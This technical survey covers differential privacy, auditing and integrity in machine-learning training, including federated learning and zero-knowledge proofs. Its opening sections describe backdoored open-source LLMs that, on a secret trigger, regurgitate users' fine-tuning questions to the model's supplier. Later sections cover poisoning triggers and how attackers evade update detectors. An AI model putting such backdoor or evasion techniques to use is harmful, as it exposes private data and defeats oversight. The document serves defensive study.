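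An attacker may not need to see the weights. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to repeat user questions from their training data when given a secret instruction. After someone else fine-tuned the models, they also repeated questions from the fine-tuning data. By querying a fine-tuned model, its original supplier could recover up to 76.3 percent of 5,000 private questions word for word, or 94.9 percent if the supplier knew the questions' opening words.

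A developer might look for such a backdoor by asking the model to repeat its training questions. With one backdoored model, a request worded differently from the secret instruction recovered 27 percent of them, against 5 percent from a clean model. But when Zhang and colleagues used a meaningless phrase as the secret instruction, a plain request recovered only 6 percent. The attack depends on a common default in fine-tuning software, which trains the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone would probably protect the questions much better.

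Wen and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, suggest that model makers publish checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. These would expose a doctored copy uploaded by a third party, but not an attack by the maker. Checking the weights is also not enough, because the program code that often comes with a model can carry an attack too. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes code that can search for passwords and identity numbers during fine-tuning.

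### Why the guarantee still holds

Poisoning cannot void the guarantee, because the definition covers every dataset, including one that an attacker has filled with records designed to expose a particular person. The privacy analysis of DP-SGD also holds for any starting weights, because it relies only on clipping each gradient and adding noise, and a tampered model cannot produce a clipped gradient longer than the clipping bound C. But tampered code that handles the raw records might store them outside the clipped gradients, and the analysis would then no longer describe what the program does.

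The guarantee limits a membership attack's detection rate, like a tampering detector's, to e^ε times its false alarm rate, plus δ. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent and with δ close to zero, an attack can detect at most 0.27 percent of members at ε = 1, or 5.5 percent at ε = 4. The 59 percent that Tramèr and colleagues achieved against models without differential privacy would be impossible at any ε below about 6.4. At ε = 8, the limit is above 100 percent, so it no longer restricts the attack.

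Leakage usually stays well below this limit because the proof assumes the worst case. In that case, one record's gradient has the maximum length C and points in a direction that no other record's gradient shares, and the attacker sees every noisy update. An ordinary record's gradient is often shorter and similar to those of other records, and most attackers see only the finished model. Many practitioners have therefore treated a large ε as safer than the limit suggests.

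Feng and Tramèr removed much of this safety margin. They built a model in which one unit responded strongly only to a chosen record. If that record was in the fine-tuning data, its clipped gradient was almost entirely in that unit's weights at every step. An attacker who could only query the finished model obtained nearly as much information as the proof allows. They conclude that budgets above about 8, which some deployed systems have used, are unsafe when the supplier of the pretrained model is not trustworthy.

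Smaller privacy budgets reduce the leakage but also make the model less useful. Zhang and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the theft of questions but often lowered quality substantially. Al Mamun and colleagues found that DP-SGD stopped poisoned models from generating the secrets. However, a second attack, which compared the model's error on many candidate numbers, still recovered secrets at budgets that left the model usable. They conclude that DP-SGD as currently deployed does not protect against attacks of this kind.

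Suppose a random nine-digit number appears in one protected record. If the model is trained without that record, an attacker who guesses a single number has a one in a billion chance of being right. Training with the record raises that chance to at most e^ε times as much, plus δ, which is about 13 in a million at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. A high success rate therefore requires a much shorter list of candidates, a larger ε, a secret that appears in several records, or a faulty implementation. With 100 candidates, an ε of 8 gives no protection, while an ε of 1 limits the attacker's success rate to about 2.7 percent.

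### Measuring leakage with planted records

Auditors use the same kind of worst-case record to measure how much a training program leaks. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* describes the method, which works as follows when δ = 0.

1. The auditor designs a record that should strongly affect the model, known as a canary, and puts k copies of it in a dataset.
2. The auditor trains hundreds of models with the canary and hundreds without it.
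3. A test, such as whether the model's error on the canary is below some threshold, classifies each model as having seen the canary or not.
4. If the test flags a share p₁ of the models that saw the canary and a share p₀ of those that did not, then ε is at least ln(p₁/p₀)/k.

With one copy, shares of 60 and 20 percent would imply an ε of at least ln 3, or about 1.1. The auditor then lowers this figure to allow for chance, which limits what an audit can prove. With 500 models of each kind and 99 percent confidence, the auditor could show only that ε is at least 4.54, even if the test never made a mistake.

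In one test on shopping records with a proven ε of 4, the audit gave a lower limit of 0.46, while an ordinary membership attack gave only 0.04. The lower limit also depended on the starting weights. In one setting on clothing pictures, again with a proven ε of 4, it was 0.89 when every model started from the same weights but only 0.08 when the weights were random. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) chose the worst starting weights they could find and got lower limits much closer to the proven value.

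Training hundreds of models is too expensive for large systems, and *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) notes that it is impractical in federated learning. An auditor can instead plant many canaries in a single training run. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a procedure in which the auditor includes some canaries, leaves out others, and then guesses from the trained model which ones were included. If a coin toss decides whether each canary is included, and δ = 0 and ε = 1, the auditor can expect to guess at most 73 percent correctly. Guessing 90 of 100 canaries correctly would therefore be strong evidence that ε is larger than 1.

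One-run audits need less computation but usually give weaker lower limits on ε. *Let's Ask Gauss* attributes part of this weakness to existing methods that reduce each canary's score to a yes or no, discarding information about the signal's strength. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), one-run audits gave lower limits close to zero at a proven ε of 1, and the results varied considerably from run to run.

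| Audit | Training data | Proven ε | Measured lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* | Shopping records | 4 | 0.46 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | MNIST, 1,000 images | 10 | 7.21 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | MNIST, all images | 10 | 6.48 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 10 | 6.95 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | CIFAR-10, all images | 10 | 4.96 |
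| *Detectability without Interference* (one run) | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.7 to 1.0 |

If an audit's lower limit on ε is above the claimed ε, that is strong evidence of an error in the program or the proof. A low result is much harder to interpret. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that the best audits of DP-SGD now come within about 30 percent of the proven ε under a wide range of assumptions about the attacker. When they added a filter that removes unusual records during training, the proven ε stayed the same, but the audits' lower limits fell, in many cases almost to zero. They acknowledge that either the filtered program leaks less than the theory allows or the audits miss some of the leakage. An audit would also miss layered noise, because the auditor does not have the secret key.

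### Filters that break the guarantee

Removing suspicious records can itself invalidate the privacy proof, so Modi and colleagues had to design their filter carefully. The proof assumes that adding one person's record changes the data used in training by one record. Many defences against poisoning judge each record by statistics of the whole dataset, such as the main directions in which the gradients vary. One extra record can shift those statistics and change which other records the filter removes. The filtered datasets with and without that record may then differ in many records, and only the much weaker group privacy bound applies.

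Their solution scores each record using only that record and the current model, which has been trained privately. Suppose the filter removes the ten records with the highest scores, and a new record is added. If the new record is not among the top ten, the filter removes the same ten as before. If it is, the filter removes it and keeps the record that used to be tenth. In both cases, the filtered datasets with and without the new record differ by exactly one record, so the original ε still holds.

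### Missing noise

Distributed noise protects people only if enough participants add their shares and keep them secret. If 100 clients are each supposed to add an equal share and 30 dishonest ones add none, the effective σ falls to 84 percent of the planned value and ε rises by roughly a fifth.

Dishonest clients can weaken the guarantee even if they add all their noise, because they can tell the server what it was and the server can subtract it. The published total still contains the full amount of noise, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem. Outsiders who don't know the 30 shares still face noise at the full σ, while the server faces only 84 percent of it.

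Noise can also be lost by accident when phones lose their connection, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of cryptographic methods for private training. Clients can compensate by adding extra noise in advance, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) suggests planning for the smallest number of clients that the protocol accepts. If the plan allows for 30 missing shares out of 100 and none are missing, the standard deviation of the total noise is about 20 percent higher than necessary.

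*Dordis* (2022) avoids this waste by letting the server remove the surplus noise once it knows how many clients dropped out. But a dishonest server could report too few dropouts and remove too much of it. In a system designed to tolerate the loss of 60 percent of clients, this could leave only 40 percent of the target noise. *Dordis* therefore uses the secure aggregation protocol to ensure that clients are correctly told who dropped out.

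### One honest client among fakes

Adding a margin for missing shares works only if a minimum number of clients can be relied on to be honest. A server that chooses the participants can reduce that number to one, as in the attack by Boenisch and colleagues. An honest client surrounded by 99 fakes is protected by noise with only about 10 percent of the planned standard deviation.

Boenisch and colleagues also varied how many of the 50 clients in a round were honest. Each client had 20 images. The server could separate out 87 percent of the target's images when the target was the only honest client, 40 percent with 10 honest clients, and none with 40. Much of this improvement in privacy came from other clients' updates overlapping with the target's in the sum, which gives no formal guarantee.

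Many of the reconstructed pictures in the paper come from tests in which the total noise was only a tenth of the clipping bound. Even if every client were honest, that noise level would give an ε of about 90 for a single round, so a server could recover less from a well-protected system than these pictures show. The tenfold loss of noise among 100 clients does not depend on the noise level used in these tests.

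Requiring clients to prove that they added genuine noise would not stop the attack. The server's fake clients could compute valid updates and add genuine noise, and the server could still subtract both because it knows them. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) combines trusted hardware with checks by the clients, but it acknowledges that a server can defeat the checks by selecting only clients it controls.

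The privacy guarantee requires enough noise whose value the server does not know. One way to ensure this is to stop the server from choosing the participants and verify that they are independent of it. Another is to generate all the noise inside a cryptographic protocol so that no participant learns its value, although Boenisch and colleagues expected this to be too resource-intensive for large models. Without either remedy, each client must add enough noise to protect its data on its own, which reduces accuracy.

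## How can anyone check that the noise and the updates are honest?

A publisher can't prove that they added enough noise by revealing it, because anyone who saw the noise could subtract it and recover the true result. This secrecy gives a dishonest publisher an excuse for almost any wrong result. Suppose the hospital's true count is 130 and a director who wants more funding publishes 145. If challenged, the director can blame the noise, since genuine noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 raises the count by 15 or more about 6 percent of the time. Examining many published results may not expose the tampering, because noise like Sun and He's can pass every feasible test.

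Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, call this excuse a perfect alibi. In their example, a server counting votes for pizza toppings leaves out voters whose preferences it knows and blames the discrepancy on privacy. Honest publishers can face suspicion too. In 2021 Alabama sued over the use of differential privacy in the census, citing the inaccuracies it introduced.

### Proving that a noisy count is honest

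A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Biswas and Cormode use such proofs to show that a published count equals the true count plus correctly drawn noise. Their method relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment hides a number but prevents the sender from changing it later. The commitment to a number x is

Com(x, r) = g^x · h^r,

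where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group and r is a random number that hides x. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, so a checker can add numbers without seeing them.

The noise is the number of heads in many coin tosses, so its distribution is nearly Gaussian. For the hospital's count, the procedure would run as follows.

1. Commit to the data. Each patient publishes a commitment to a 1 or a 0, proves that it contains one of those two values, and privately gives the hospital the value and its random number.
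2. Commit to private coins. The hospital chooses a 1 or a 0 for each coin, publishes the commitments, and proves that each contains a 1 or a 0.
3. Toss public coins. For each private coin, the hospital and the checker jointly toss a public one. Both commit to a random number before either reveals it, and the sum of the two numbers decides the toss. The result is fair if at least one of them chose at random.
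4. Combine the coins. Wherever the public coin shows 1, the hospital flips its private coin.
5. Publish the total. The hospital adds the resulting coins to the count and publishes the sum, along with the combined random number needed to check it.
6. Check the total. The checker adjusts the commitments to match the public coins, multiplies all the commitments together, and confirms that the product is a commitment to the published total.

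The hospital could rig its private coins in step 2, but it would gain nothing, because turning a rigged coin over at random makes the result fair. The checker sees the public coins but not the private ones, so the noise stays secret. Readers subtract half the number of coins from the total, because that is the expected number of heads.

### Costs and assumptions

In a test with a million clients and about 262,000 coins, the computation took about 19 seconds, not counting communication. Nearly all of that time went on the coins. The paper gives ε as both 1.25 and 0.88 for this test, but its own formula for n coins,

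ε = 10 · √(ln(2/δ)/n),

gives a much stronger guarantee of about 0.05. By the same formula, the hospital would need only about 4,900 coins for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, which should take less than a second. The noise would have a standard deviation of 35 instead of 9.7, mainly because the formula is very cautious.

The method is secure only against people with limited computing power. Someone who could solve the discrete logarithm problem (finding x from g^x) could change a committed number and cheat. Biswas and Cormode prove that no method can avoid assuming some limit on computing power. If two parties with unlimited computing power could generate provably fair secret coins, they could reveal them to get fair public coins. Cryptographers had already shown that fair public coins are impossible without some computationally hard problem.

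The hospital learns the noise in step 4, before it publishes anything, so it could also abandon a run it disliked and start again. Biswas and Cormode do not count this as a breach, because the checker would notice. The protection therefore depends on somebody recording abandoned runs and asking about them.

A dishonest software supplier is harder to guard against. The public coins guarantee the distribution of the noise, so layered noise like Sun and He's could not pass the check. But the secrecy of the noise depends on the hospital's private coins. If the supplier's software chose those coins in a way the supplier could predict, the supplier could combine them with the public coins and subtract the noise, and the proof would still be valid. The hospital therefore needs at least one source of randomness that the supplier does not control.

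### Proving a whole training run

Training needs a much longer proof, because noise is added at every step to clipped gradients that the checker cannot see. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe their *Confidential-DPproof* as the first zero-knowledge proof for DP-SGD. The trainer commits to the dataset and to a secret random number. An auditor then replies with another random number, and the two numbers together seed all the randomness in training. Without this exchange, a trainer could try many seeds and keep the one that gave the most accurate model, or pick noise that happened to be small. The trainer then proves that every gradient, clipping operation, noise value and update follows from the committed data and the seed.

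Proving the training of a complete image network would have taken too much computation, so Shamsabadi and colleagues used a fixed feature extractor to turn each image into a list of numbers. They proved only the training of a logistic regression, a simple model that classifies those lists. On CIFAR-10, the proof took about 4 hours for a model with 80 percent accuracy at ε = 0.18, and 100 hours for one with 91 percent accuracy at ε = 0.55. The certificate does not protect the public images used to train the CIFAR-10 extractor.

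The certificate shows that the trainer used the agreed settings, but the auditor must still work out which ε they give. That calculation assumes that each example enters a batch independently at random, whereas the program shuffled the data and divided them into batches. Shamsabadi and colleagues say that proving random selection instead would add negligible overhead. They also acknowledge that a trainer could manipulate the data before committing to them, for example by mixing information from several people into one record. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a valid certificate can overstate the privacy of some people in the dataset, because a proof of private training covers only the committed data, which the trainer chooses.

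### Checking the answer instead of the work

Bell and colleagues made the proof much shorter by changing the training method. They consider convex problems, in which the error as a function of the parameters is shaped like a bowl. Finding the bottom can take many steps, but checking a proposed answer takes only one measurement of the slope, which is zero only at the bottom. The trainer can therefore search in any way and needs to prove only that the slope at the final answer is close to zero.

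Their algorithm trains in phases, using half the data in the first phase, a quarter in the second, and so on. Each phase penalises the model for moving away from the previous phase's result, and the penalty grows with each phase. The penalty makes the training objective curve more steeply around its minimum, so a single record can move that minimum only slightly. The trainer then adds noise scaled to that small movement and proves that the noise is correct. Across all the phases, the proof covers one gradient per training example, however many gradients the trainer used to search for the minimum.

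On MNIST, the proof took about 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the earlier method, but this comparison overstates the improvement from the new algorithm. The number of gradients to prove fell from about 225,000 to 60,000, a factor of less than four. The rest of the speed-up came mostly from proving each gradient faster, in about 0.2 seconds instead of 1.6. Much of that difference is probably due to an easier task, since the new model only had to tell zeros from other digits, using the 784 pixels directly.

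Training the model without a proof took less than 20 seconds, so producing the proof still takes far longer than the training itself. The method does not apply to ordinary deep networks, although an organisation could use it to train the last layer of one. Bell and colleagues leave open how to verify the choice of training settings. A company that trains on the same data many times and publishes the best model has used more of its privacy budget than a proof of the final run would show.

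The protocol can produce a record that anyone can check, provided there is a trusted source of public randomness. However, the version that Bell and colleagues timed does not produce such a record, so the public would still have to trust the auditor.

### Proofs for deep networks

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) extended proofs of DP-SGD to deep networks. It proves each training step separately and folds each new proof into the previous one. The final proof is only about 4 kilobytes and a checker can verify it in a few milliseconds, so the trainer does nearly all the work.

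| Network | Parameters | Time to prove 20 batches | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, MNIST | 101,770 | 53 seconds | 3.2 milliseconds |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 421,642 | 3.6 minutes | 2.4 milliseconds |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 86 minutes | 5.0 milliseconds |

Twenty batches contain 640 images. At the same rate, proving one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take nearly five days on the single processor core used in the tests, and training usually needs many passes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters and training examples, a proof for VaultGemma would take more than a million years on one core. Faster hardware and parallel computing would help, but private training of large language models is far beyond what this system can prove.

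The paper contradicts itself about whether the proof covers the calculation of ε. One passage describes the calculation as part of the proof, and another says the proof certifies neither the calculation nor the choice of settings, so a careful auditor would recalculate ε.

The source of the randomness is also weaker than in *Confidential-DPproof*, because the trainer derives the seed from its own secret number and no auditor contributes to it. A trainer could try many secret numbers in private and keep one that gave convenient noise. Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend recording the commitment publicly before training and adding outside randomness that the trainer cannot predict. An organisation that wants a meaningful certificate should require both.

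The noise may have a flaw that the proof cannot reveal, because the proof shows only that the program ran correctly. The program generates noise values in pairs, using a random angle and a random distance, and looks up the sine and cosine in a table of 256 angles. The paper's description of the implementation does not mention any interpolation between these angles. Without it, every pair of noise values would point in one of 256 directions. Someone who knew the other records could then test which of two databases fitted the pattern, much as the rounding attacks did. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that small numerical errors add only a negligible amount to δ, but limiting the size of each error does not guarantee this.

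### Updates that the server cannot see

*VeriDP* also works in federated learning. Each client proves that it clipped its gradients and added the noise, and the server checks the proof before using the update. Malicious clients could then no longer leave out the noise. If they also could not choose their own seeds, they could not coordinate the noise as in Li and colleagues' strongest attack. They could still add genuine noise to a malicious update, which weakens the backdoor but makes it harder to detect.

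In this arrangement, the server receives every client's update. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, which protects privacy but disables the defences that inspect them. It can be built by splitting each contribution between two servers. Suppose a patient with diabetes splits a 1 into two random-looking numbers, 58 and 44, and sends one to each server. The servers count modulo 101, so 58 + 44 = 102 wraps around to 1. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the two totals together give the number of patients with diabetes. However, a dishonest patient could split a 50 instead of a 1 and be counted as 50 people.

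Biswas and Cormode prevent this by having each patient publish a commitment to both numbers. Multiplying the two commitments gives a commitment to the patient's real answer, and the patient proves that it is a 1 or a 0. Two existing systems, Prio and Poplar, make similar checks about ten times faster, but one dishonest server in either system can make an honest client fail the check or help a dishonest client submit an invalid value. Public commitments prevent both attacks, but each server still has to add enough noise on its own to protect everyone, because a dishonest server could reveal its share of the noise to the checker.

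Model updates need a different check because their entries can take many values. RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN, three research systems from the early 2020s, combine secure aggregation with proofs that each hidden update meets a stated condition, such as a maximum length. A length limit restores some of the protection of clipping by the server, because a client can no longer use secure aggregation to hide an update that is too long.

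What the limit achieves depends on whether it applies before or after the client adds noise. Suppose 1,000 clients train a model with a million parameters and share the work of adding noise, with a noise multiplier of 1. An honest update has a length of at most C after clipping, but each client's share of the noise is about 32C long. A limit on the noisy update must therefore allow a length of about 32C. A malicious client could leave out its noise and use the whole allowance for a harmful change, which would give it 32 times the influence of an honest client. To close this gap, the client has to prove separately that it clipped the update and that it generated the noise correctly. (These figures follow from the geometry of random noise, not from tests of the three systems.)

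Even a strict limit on an update's length does not reveal what the update does. A backdoor can fit within the clipping bound, and several malicious clients can each contribute part of it. Detecting these clients usually requires comparing clients' updates. When the updates are hidden, the comparison has to happen inside the cryptographic protocol, as robust aggregation does in the second version of *DP-BREM*.

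### Open code, formal verification and trusted hardware

Organisations that find these proofs impractical can examine the software instead. Sun and He recommend open-source libraries such as OpenDP, Opacus and diffprivlib, along with formal verification and cryptographic proofs. But open-source code does not show which program a server is running.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property, such as differential privacy. It could catch a flaw like the possible one in *VeriDP*'s noise if the proof covered the arithmetic the computer actually performs. Abdolmaleki and colleagues list several such tools, including SampCert and Fuzzi, but point out that they do not stop anyone from tampering with the program when it runs. Formal verification therefore works best with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that the operator ran the verified program.

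Trusted hardware can show which program ran without days of computation to generate a proof. A secure processor isolates the program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement identifying the program. Clients can check the signature before they send any data. However, everyone has to trust the processor's manufacturer and hope that nobody breaks the isolation. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the general trade-off in such systems, which need either more trusted hardware, at the clients as well as the server, or a trusted third party. The processor will also run a sabotaged program and sign a statement for it, so somebody still has to examine the code.

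The next table compares the methods against the four kinds of attacker.

| Method | Contributes false data | Controls a client | Runs the server or training | Supplies the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a noisy count | Not covered | Must submit a permitted value | Covered | Cannot distort the noise but may be able to predict it |
| Proof of private training | Not covered | Covered if every client proves its steps | Covered for the committed data | Cannot replace the agreed noise program but may be able to predict the noise |
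| Secure aggregation with length checks | Not covered | Influence limited | Cannot see single updates, unless it fills the round with its own clients | Not covered |
| Open code | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if experts read the version in use |
| Formal verification | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered for the verified parts |
| Trusted hardware | Not covered | Covered if clients have it | Covered if the server has it | Not covered without a review of the code |

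### Valid proofs about false data

None of these methods detects poisoned data. If 200 fictitious diabetics register at the hospital, each can commit to a 1 and prove that the value is permitted. The hospital can then prove that it added up the answers correctly and drew the noise fairly, and the published count will still be around 330. Similarly, a company could prove that it clipped the gradient of every poisoned document in its training data and added the right noise.

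Detecting false data requires evidence about where the data came from. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022) discusses a survey that takes people's ages from their digitally signed identity cards. The software proves that the noisy result follows from signed data, without revealing anyone's age. This prevents respondents from lying about their age, and makes it hard for an attacker to add fake respondents if the survey accepts each card only once.

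Most training data have no such signature. A signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but the issuer may have been mistaken or dishonest. An attacker with a genuine account can also sign a poisoned document.

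## How should privacy and security be analysed together?

An organisation that wants both private training and protection from tampering usually needs several defences, which can interfere with each other. For example, secure aggregation hides the updates that an outlier detector needs to inspect. The main published frameworks help with parts of the analysis, but they do not show how to assess a system's privacy and its resistance to tampering under a single set of assumptions.

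### What the existing frameworks cover

In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024) tried to predict how a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others. They suggest that these side effects arise because defences change how much a model overfits its training data or memorises individual records. To predict an interaction, an analyst looks for a factor that affects both the defence and the other risk. For instance, private training tends to leave training examples closer to the boundary between one answer and another, where inputs are easier to push across. The method therefore predicts that private training makes a model more vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a finished model.

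The method gives no prediction for poisoning. Duddu and colleagues list private training and poisoning among the pairs it does not cover, because the two share too few important factors, and the experiments they surveyed disagreed. They also note that their factors show correlation, not cause, and they leave mathematical modelling to later work.

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) followed this up in *AMULET* with software for measuring interactions. In one test, they fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters to judge whether short texts were positive or negative. Some of the 67,349 training examples contained a backdoor trigger. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

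| Poisoned examples | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

DP-SGD appears to stop backdoors when tested with only 67 poisoned examples, but appears useless when tested with only 3,367. Waheed and colleagues note this and attribute the pattern to group privacy. I doubt that group privacy is the whole explanation. At ε = 1, it places no useful limit on the influence of 67 records, and at ε = 8 it hardly limits the influence of even one. Yet both budgets stopped the smaller attacks almost equally well. Clipping, which both runs used, may account for most of the protection.

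A filter designed to remove triggers from text did better against this attack. It kept the success rate between 7 and 8 percent for every number of poisoned examples and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. DP-SGD lowered accuracy by up to two points at ε = 8 and nearly eight at ε = 1. The attackers in these tests only contributed data. The library's published list of attacks includes none by malicious clients in federated learning.

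According to *Landseer* (2026), recent work has combined at most two defences, so larger combinations remain little studied. In *Defenses at Odds* (2026), researchers tested 144 ordered combinations, applying one defence to a language model and then another. The second defence sometimes weakened the protection from the first, depending on the order and the model. The researchers trained each combination only once, so their results show that such conflicts occur but not how reliably a given pair produces one.

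NIST published separate guidance on privacy and on security in March 2025. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) helps organisations judge privacy claims, such as a vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. It arranges the factors to check in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common mistakes, called privacy hazards. Its subject is privacy, however, and a system with a sound privacy guarantee can still learn a backdoor from poisoned data.

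NIST's other publication, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is a good checklist for deciding which attackers to consider. Vassilev and colleagues intend it as a common language for later standards and practice guides. Because it only classifies attacks, analysts still have to calculate what happens to a particular system's ε when, for example, three of its participants collude.

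### How early tests of adversarial examples misled

Research on private training and adversarial examples shows how easily a joint analysis can go wrong. In 2020, Tursynbek and colleagues reported that some privately trained models seemed to resist adversarial examples better than ordinary ones. They had tested the models with attacks that use the gradient to find changes to an input that increase the model's error.

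Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, repeated such tests on MNIST and added an attack that needs only the model's answers. It starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping the answer wrong. One private model had resisted the gradient attack, but the new attack fooled it 95 percent of the time, compared with only 19 percent for the non-private version of the same network. Most of the private model's gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large, a problem known as gradient masking, so the gradient attack had little useful information to follow.

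*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) does not convey the correction accurately. It cites what appear to be the same two figures as success rates for membership inference, which is an attack on privacy and does not involve fooling a model.

Private training does not always make models this fragile. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger also varied the clipping bound while keeping the noise multiplier at 1.3. The attack succeeded 22 percent of the time with a bound of 1 and 87 percent with a bound of 10. The two models were equally private, because the clipping bound does not affect ε.

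Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, found an even larger gap on CIFAR-10. They compared two models with ε = 2 but different clipping bounds and learning rates. The models were 90 and 93 percent accurate on unaltered images, but 69 and 0.16 percent accurate, respectively, under the same attack. A non-private model that they had also tuned for robustness was 54 percent accurate under attack. This is good evidence that ε alone is almost no guide to resistance to adversarial examples. It is weaker evidence that the first model was truly robust, because the main tests used only gradient-based attacks, which gradient masking defeats.

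Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived an upper limit on a small network's error under attack and showed that the limit rises with the privacy noise. The actual error could stay well below that limit, but in their test on artificial data it also rose for some groups of examples.

Earlier research on attacks that reconstruct training images made a related mistake. It found a trade-off between a model's privacy and its robustness, but suggested that defences that block gradients were exempt. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026) reports that the trade-off applies to these defences too when attackers adapt to them. A test of a noisy system should likewise assume that attackers know about the noise.

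### A hypothetical consortium of 100 hospitals

Suppose 100 hospitals want to train a model that flags chest X-rays for urgent review. They start from a public image model and train only its last layer, which has 1,000 parameters. In each of 100 rounds, every hospital clips its update to a length of 1 and sends it in. The sum of the updates receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 in every parameter. (The example is invented, and its figures come from the formulas for Gaussian noise.)

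The analysis begins with who could misbehave and how.

- Someone who enters data at a hospital can add false records.
- A hospital can send a malicious update, leave out noise it should have added, or tell others what its noise was.
- The server's operator can choose who takes part and alter the finished model.
- The software supplier can tamper with the noise or make it predictable.

The consortium then decides which of these people might work together. It assumes that up to m hospitals collude and share everything they know with the server, that the server follows the protocol, and that independent experts have checked the software. A hospital with false records needs no separate treatment, because it can do no more harm through its update than a dishonest hospital can.

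The privacy claim and the security claim must rest on the same assumptions. Otherwise, a consortium might publish a privacy claim that holds only if the server cannot see individual updates, alongside a claim about tampering that holds only if the server inspects every update. Each claim could be correct for some system, but both could hold for the same system only if the inspection takes place inside a cryptographic protocol.

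### The two claims

The privacy claim treats one hospital's entire contribution as a single record. This also protects each patient whose records are at only one hospital. A patient treated at three hospitals has the weaker protection of group privacy. Over 100 rounds, one hospital's influence in a single direction can total 100, and the total noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 100. With δ = 0.00001, this gives an ε of about 4.4.

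The consortium should also check that the proof behind this figure covers the program it runs. Versions of DP-SGD differ in details such as the number they divide the noisy sum by, and *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) gives a corrected analysis of their privacy.

The integrity claim limits how far dishonest hospitals can raise the chance of a bad outcome, such as a model that passes any X-ray with a certain mark as healthy. Suppose this outcome would have a 1 percent chance if the dishonest hospitals stayed out. When the server clips the updates and adds the noise, each dishonest hospital can shift the result by at most one standard deviation of the noise. The chance with m dishonest hospitals is therefore at most

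Φ(m − 2.33),

where −2.33 is the point below which a standard normal variable falls 1 percent of the time.

The effect of collusion on ε depends on who adds the noise. If a trusted server adds it, ε remains 4.4 however many hospitals collude. If each hospital adds a share with a standard deviation of 1, m colluding hospitals can tell the server their shares, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − m/100).

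| Dishonest hospitals | ε when hospitals supply the noise | Highest possible chance of the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 1% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 75% |
| 5 | 4.5 | over 99% |
| 20 | 5.0 | no limit |
| 50 | 6.6 | no limit |

The last column is for central noise. If each hospital adds a share of the noise instead, the figures are slightly higher, provided that every hospital proves it clipped its update and added its share.

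Five dishonest hospitals are enough to remove any guarantee against a backdoor in this system, although even twenty weaken the privacy of the others only a little. Someone who looked only at ε would therefore overestimate how well the system copes with collusion. The consortium could try to obtain a stronger integrity guarantee, for example by using robust aggregation on a trusted server, or by training many models and certifying individual predictions, as in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*.

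### Testing a detector against someone who knows it

Now suppose the hospitals do not trust the server and each adds local noise with a standard deviation of 10. Every honest hospital then keeps its ε of 4.4 even if all the others collude. But the noise increases the length of an honest update from at most 1 to about 316. If the server checks only the length of each update, a dishonest hospital can leave out the noise and send a malicious change of length 316.

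The server can do much better by averaging each hospital's updates over all 100 rounds, which makes a steady push stand out from the noise. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest hospitals, or about one per training run, the server would always catch a hospital that pushed by 316 in every round.

The detector's perfect score would not hold against an attacker who knew the threshold, added genuine noise and pushed less. The detector would catch a push of 15 about 99 percent of the time, a push of 10 about 44 percent, and a push of 5 only about 4 percent. A push of 5 is still five times as long as the longest honest update. The detector is worth having because it cuts an attacker's influence from 316 to somewhere between 5 and 10, but it does not bring that influence down to 1.

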